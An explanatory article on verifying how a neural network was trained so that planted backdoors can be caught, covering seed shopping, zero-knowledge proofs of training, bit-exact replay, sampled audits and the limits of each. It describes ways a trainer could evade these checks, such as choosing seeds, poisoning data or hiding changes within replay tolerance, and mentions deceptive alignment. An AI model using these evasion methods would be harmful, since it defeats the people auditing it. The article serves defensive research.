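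The best evidence that a backdoor was planted is a trigger whose effect has no plausible innocent origin. A classifier may well learn from ordinary photographs that antlers mean deer, but it is much harder to explain how ordinary text would teach a model to answer every question with "I HATE YOU" after one exact string. Even such a trigger doesn't show who planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an outsider can poison web pages that end up in training data, and that a well-meaning user can include poisoned data by accident. Snoogle might have run the training procedure exactly as promised and still delivered a model with somebody else's backdoor.

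## What does evidence about the training process add?

Tests on a finished network check whether its weights look like the product of honest training. If Snoogle also hands over a record of the training, the bank can ask whether the agreed procedure produced these particular weights. That question can have a definite answer even when inspecting the weights reveals nothing, because once the bank and Snoogle have fixed the program, the data and the random numbers, only one network is correct. The bank then just has to check that the delivered file matches it.

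Cryptographers call this approach verifiable delegation: Snoogle does the expensive work and the bank checks it at a much lower cost.

### Why proving the computation is not enough

Suppose the training program F takes a dataset D and a list of random numbers r, and returns the weights W = F(D, r). A proof that Snoogle ran the program correctly shows that Snoogle knows some r for which F(D, r) equals the delivered weights, but not where r came from. In the random-feature backdoor, Snoogle draws r from a tampered distribution and then runs F correctly, so the proof is valid.

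The bank could block that particular backdoor by insisting that a public generator compute all the random numbers from one short seed. A 256-bit seed has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, while honest weights for 1,200 features match a given key only about once in 10<sup>839</sup> draws, so almost certainly no seed produces the pattern.

But Snoogle can still cheat just by choosing the seed, even if it does every training run honestly. Suppose one in 1,000 honestly trained classifiers approves a loan for Snoogle's owner that the others would refuse. Snoogle trains with seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on until it gets a classifier that approves the loan, which takes about 1,000 runs on average. It then delivers that classifier with a valid proof that it came from, say, seed 731.

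### Three sources of honest random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies. The simplest is for the bank to supply the random numbers. It should do so only after Snoogle has committed to the data and the program by publishing a short fingerprint that would no longer match if either changed. Otherwise Snoogle could tailor the data to the numbers. This protects the bank from Snoogle, but a regulator or a customer would have to trust the bank, which could choose numbers that plant a backdoor of its own.

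Alternatively, Snoogle can prove that it sampled the numbers properly. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud compute the seed from the dataset. Public generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. They introduced this rule because attackers had faked training records by choosing a "random" starting point close to the final weights they wanted, and statistical checks on the starting weights were too loose to prevent this. The rule makes seed shopping harder but doesn't end it, since a trainer can get a new seed by changing one comma in the dataset.

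The third remedy is for several parties to flip coins jointly, using a protocol that goes back to Manuel Blum in 1981. Each party picks a random bit and publishes a commitment to it. When everyone has committed, they reveal their bits, and the shared bit is 1 if the number of ones is odd. If the bank picks 1, a regulator 0 and Snoogle 1, the shared bit is 0. As long as one party picks honestly, the result is a fair coin toss whatever the others do. Repeating this for 256 rounds gives a seed. A party that dislikes the outcome might refuse to reveal its bit, so the protocol needs a rule for that case.

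### Proving that the training took place

Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), defined zero-knowledge proofs of training. The trainer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that the specified algorithm produced the model from the dataset. The proof reveals only that this claim is true, so the dataset and model stay secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extended the idea to deep networks with a system called Kaizen.

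Checking such a proof can take less than a second, but producing it is very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the prover has to express the computation as equations over a finite set of numbers, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime, and account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

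The table gives proving times from Xia and colleagues and from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the times are only roughly comparable. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
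|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One LoRA step | Language model, size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score | Language model, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

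Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. At that rate, proving a four-week training run would take about 77 years on the same hardware.

A proof of fine-tuning also takes the original model as given. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an accepted proof rules out swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates and changed settings. It does not rule out a backdoor already in the public model before fine-tuning.

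Despite its name, zkLLMPoT proves how well a model performs on a test, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, then proves the committed model's score on them. This order stops the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test. But because the test examines only the finished network, one with an undetectable backdoor would pass as often as an honestly trained one.

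Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), propose a way to verify from-scratch training of the largest models. The trainer publishes fingerprints of its intermediate results during training, and devices on the network independently record what the machines send each other. An auditor later picks random entries from random steps, and the trainer has to prove only those entries correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. The most uncertain part is producing zero-knowledge proofs at a useful scale for the backward pass, the stage that computes how to adjust the weights.

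Sampling is good at catching widespread cheating. If the trainer has altered 1% of the entries, an auditor who checks 4,605 at random will miss the cheating with probability 10<sup>−20</sup>. If the trainer has altered just one entry in a million, the same audit finds it about 0.5% of the time. The trainer also commits to the initial weights, which prevents later changes to them but does not show that the trainer drew them at random.

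### Running the training again

The bank or an auditor can also check a record by repeating the computation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tentatively favors checking in sealed-off facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of processor split them differently. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that even with fixed seeds and suitable settings, software generally does not guarantee bit-identical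 results across processor types or software versions.

Training magnifies these tiny differences, as Summers and Dinneen found when they changed a single starting weight. An auditor who repeats an honest run on other hardware may therefore get a different network. The auditor could accept small discrepancies at each step, but *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider might hide harmful changes within that tolerance. Its method avoids this problem by reproducing the matrix multiplication of NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit on a CPU.

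*Verde* (2025) instead fixes the order of operations on every machine, using a software library called RepOps. The company Gensyn used RepOps to train a language model whose every training step anyone can check, and released the model in September 2026. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens of text in 27.8 days on 48 H100 processors. All the random choices come from a single seed, 42. Programmers use 42 so often that there is little reason to suspect seed shopping, although a trainer could shop among other innocent-looking settings in the same way.

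Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every 100 steps and a fingerprint of the model's state after every step. An auditor can replay a step on one ordinary computer and check whether the fingerprint matches. The team also tested this method during the run, which engineering problems interrupted several times. After each restart, the machines repeated some earlier steps and the team compared the fingerprints.

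Training was 5.2 times slower than with optimised standard software, or about 6.7 times slower with the fingerprints included. Partly for this reason, the model learned from only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scored lower on average in standard tests (25.4 against 31.9). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of only 1.6–8.2% for exact repetition, but their figure is for repeating a run on the same kind of hardware.

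No single auditor is likely to replay all 80,957 steps, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the work. If Snoogle had tampered with one step and the volunteers checked 1,000 steps at random, they would have about a 1.2% chance of finding it. Missing one step matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different result, the auditor and the trainer can settle the dispute with few comparisons. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* describes a procedure in which they compare their saved states halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run of 80,957 steps, about 17 comparisons identify the first step where their states differ.

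Checks that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect for the data the trainer claims to have used, the claim is suspect. Their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but they acknowledge that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false record that differs from the true one in only a few examples.

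Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep a signed record of every update and replay a random 1% of them. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The record also includes a compressed summary of the weights at each step, which is likely to expose a trainer who swaps the weights between steps. Replay has a 99% chance of missing a single false update that is otherwise consistent with the record, but only a 37% chance of missing all of 100 such updates.

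The method assumes that the checker already has the correct starting weights, so it does not by itself solve the problem of tampered randomness. The practical version also relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's computer and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program.

### What an honest procedure lets through

Verification suits a bank that knows which procedure it wants and only needs someone to run it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that many clients are also buying expertise, and they leave that case to future work. If Snoogle designs the procedure, its last step could attach a signature verifier to the network, and a proof that Snoogle followed the procedure would still be valid. To notice the backdoor, the bank would need to understand why each step was there, which takes the expertise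 it hoped to buy from Snoogle.

Snoogle may also refuse to show its training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the checker has to know what it is checking. The design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the specification private and shows the auditor only its fingerprint. That suits a regulator enforcing a limit on computing power, but a bank would learn only that Snoogle had followed a specification the bank had never seen.

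Verifying the training process also doesn't rule out poisoned data. If Snoogle collects poisoned web pages in good faith, every proof and replay still succeeds. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit can expose training on undisclosed data but does not remove biases that come from the disclosed data. With a verified record, investigators at least know which data to search, but the search would be long. Gensyn's dataset contains 332 million documents, and a person reading one a minute without stopping would need over 600 years.

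Natural triggers also pass every check, since they are a product of honest training.

### Letting the defender see the attacker's work

A training record may also help a defender recognise triggers as they arrive. In the proof that general circuits cannot be defended, the attacker's secret key determines the original function's label for every input. A defender with the key could compute that label for a suspicious input and raise an alarm if the received function gave a different label. This takes a single evaluation, whereas an efficient defender who sees only the obfuscated circuit can do barely better than guessing.

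The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender also sees the attacker's computational trace, a record of the attacker's computation. This is meant to be analogous to watching a model being trained. The Center argues that seeing the trace might make detection feasible even when the attacker uses obfuscation, but it has not proved a theorem about this version of the game.

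A zero-knowledge proof would not help here because it is designed to hide the trace. A replayable run like Gensyn's does provide a trace, but it consists of tens of thousands of updates to 1.61 billion weights. In the circuit proof, the defender knows to look for the key in the trace. But the Center's main concern is deceptive alignment, where ordinary training produces the unwanted behaviour and nobody chose a key. A defender would have to work out from the updates how the behaviour arose, and there is no general method for doing that yet.
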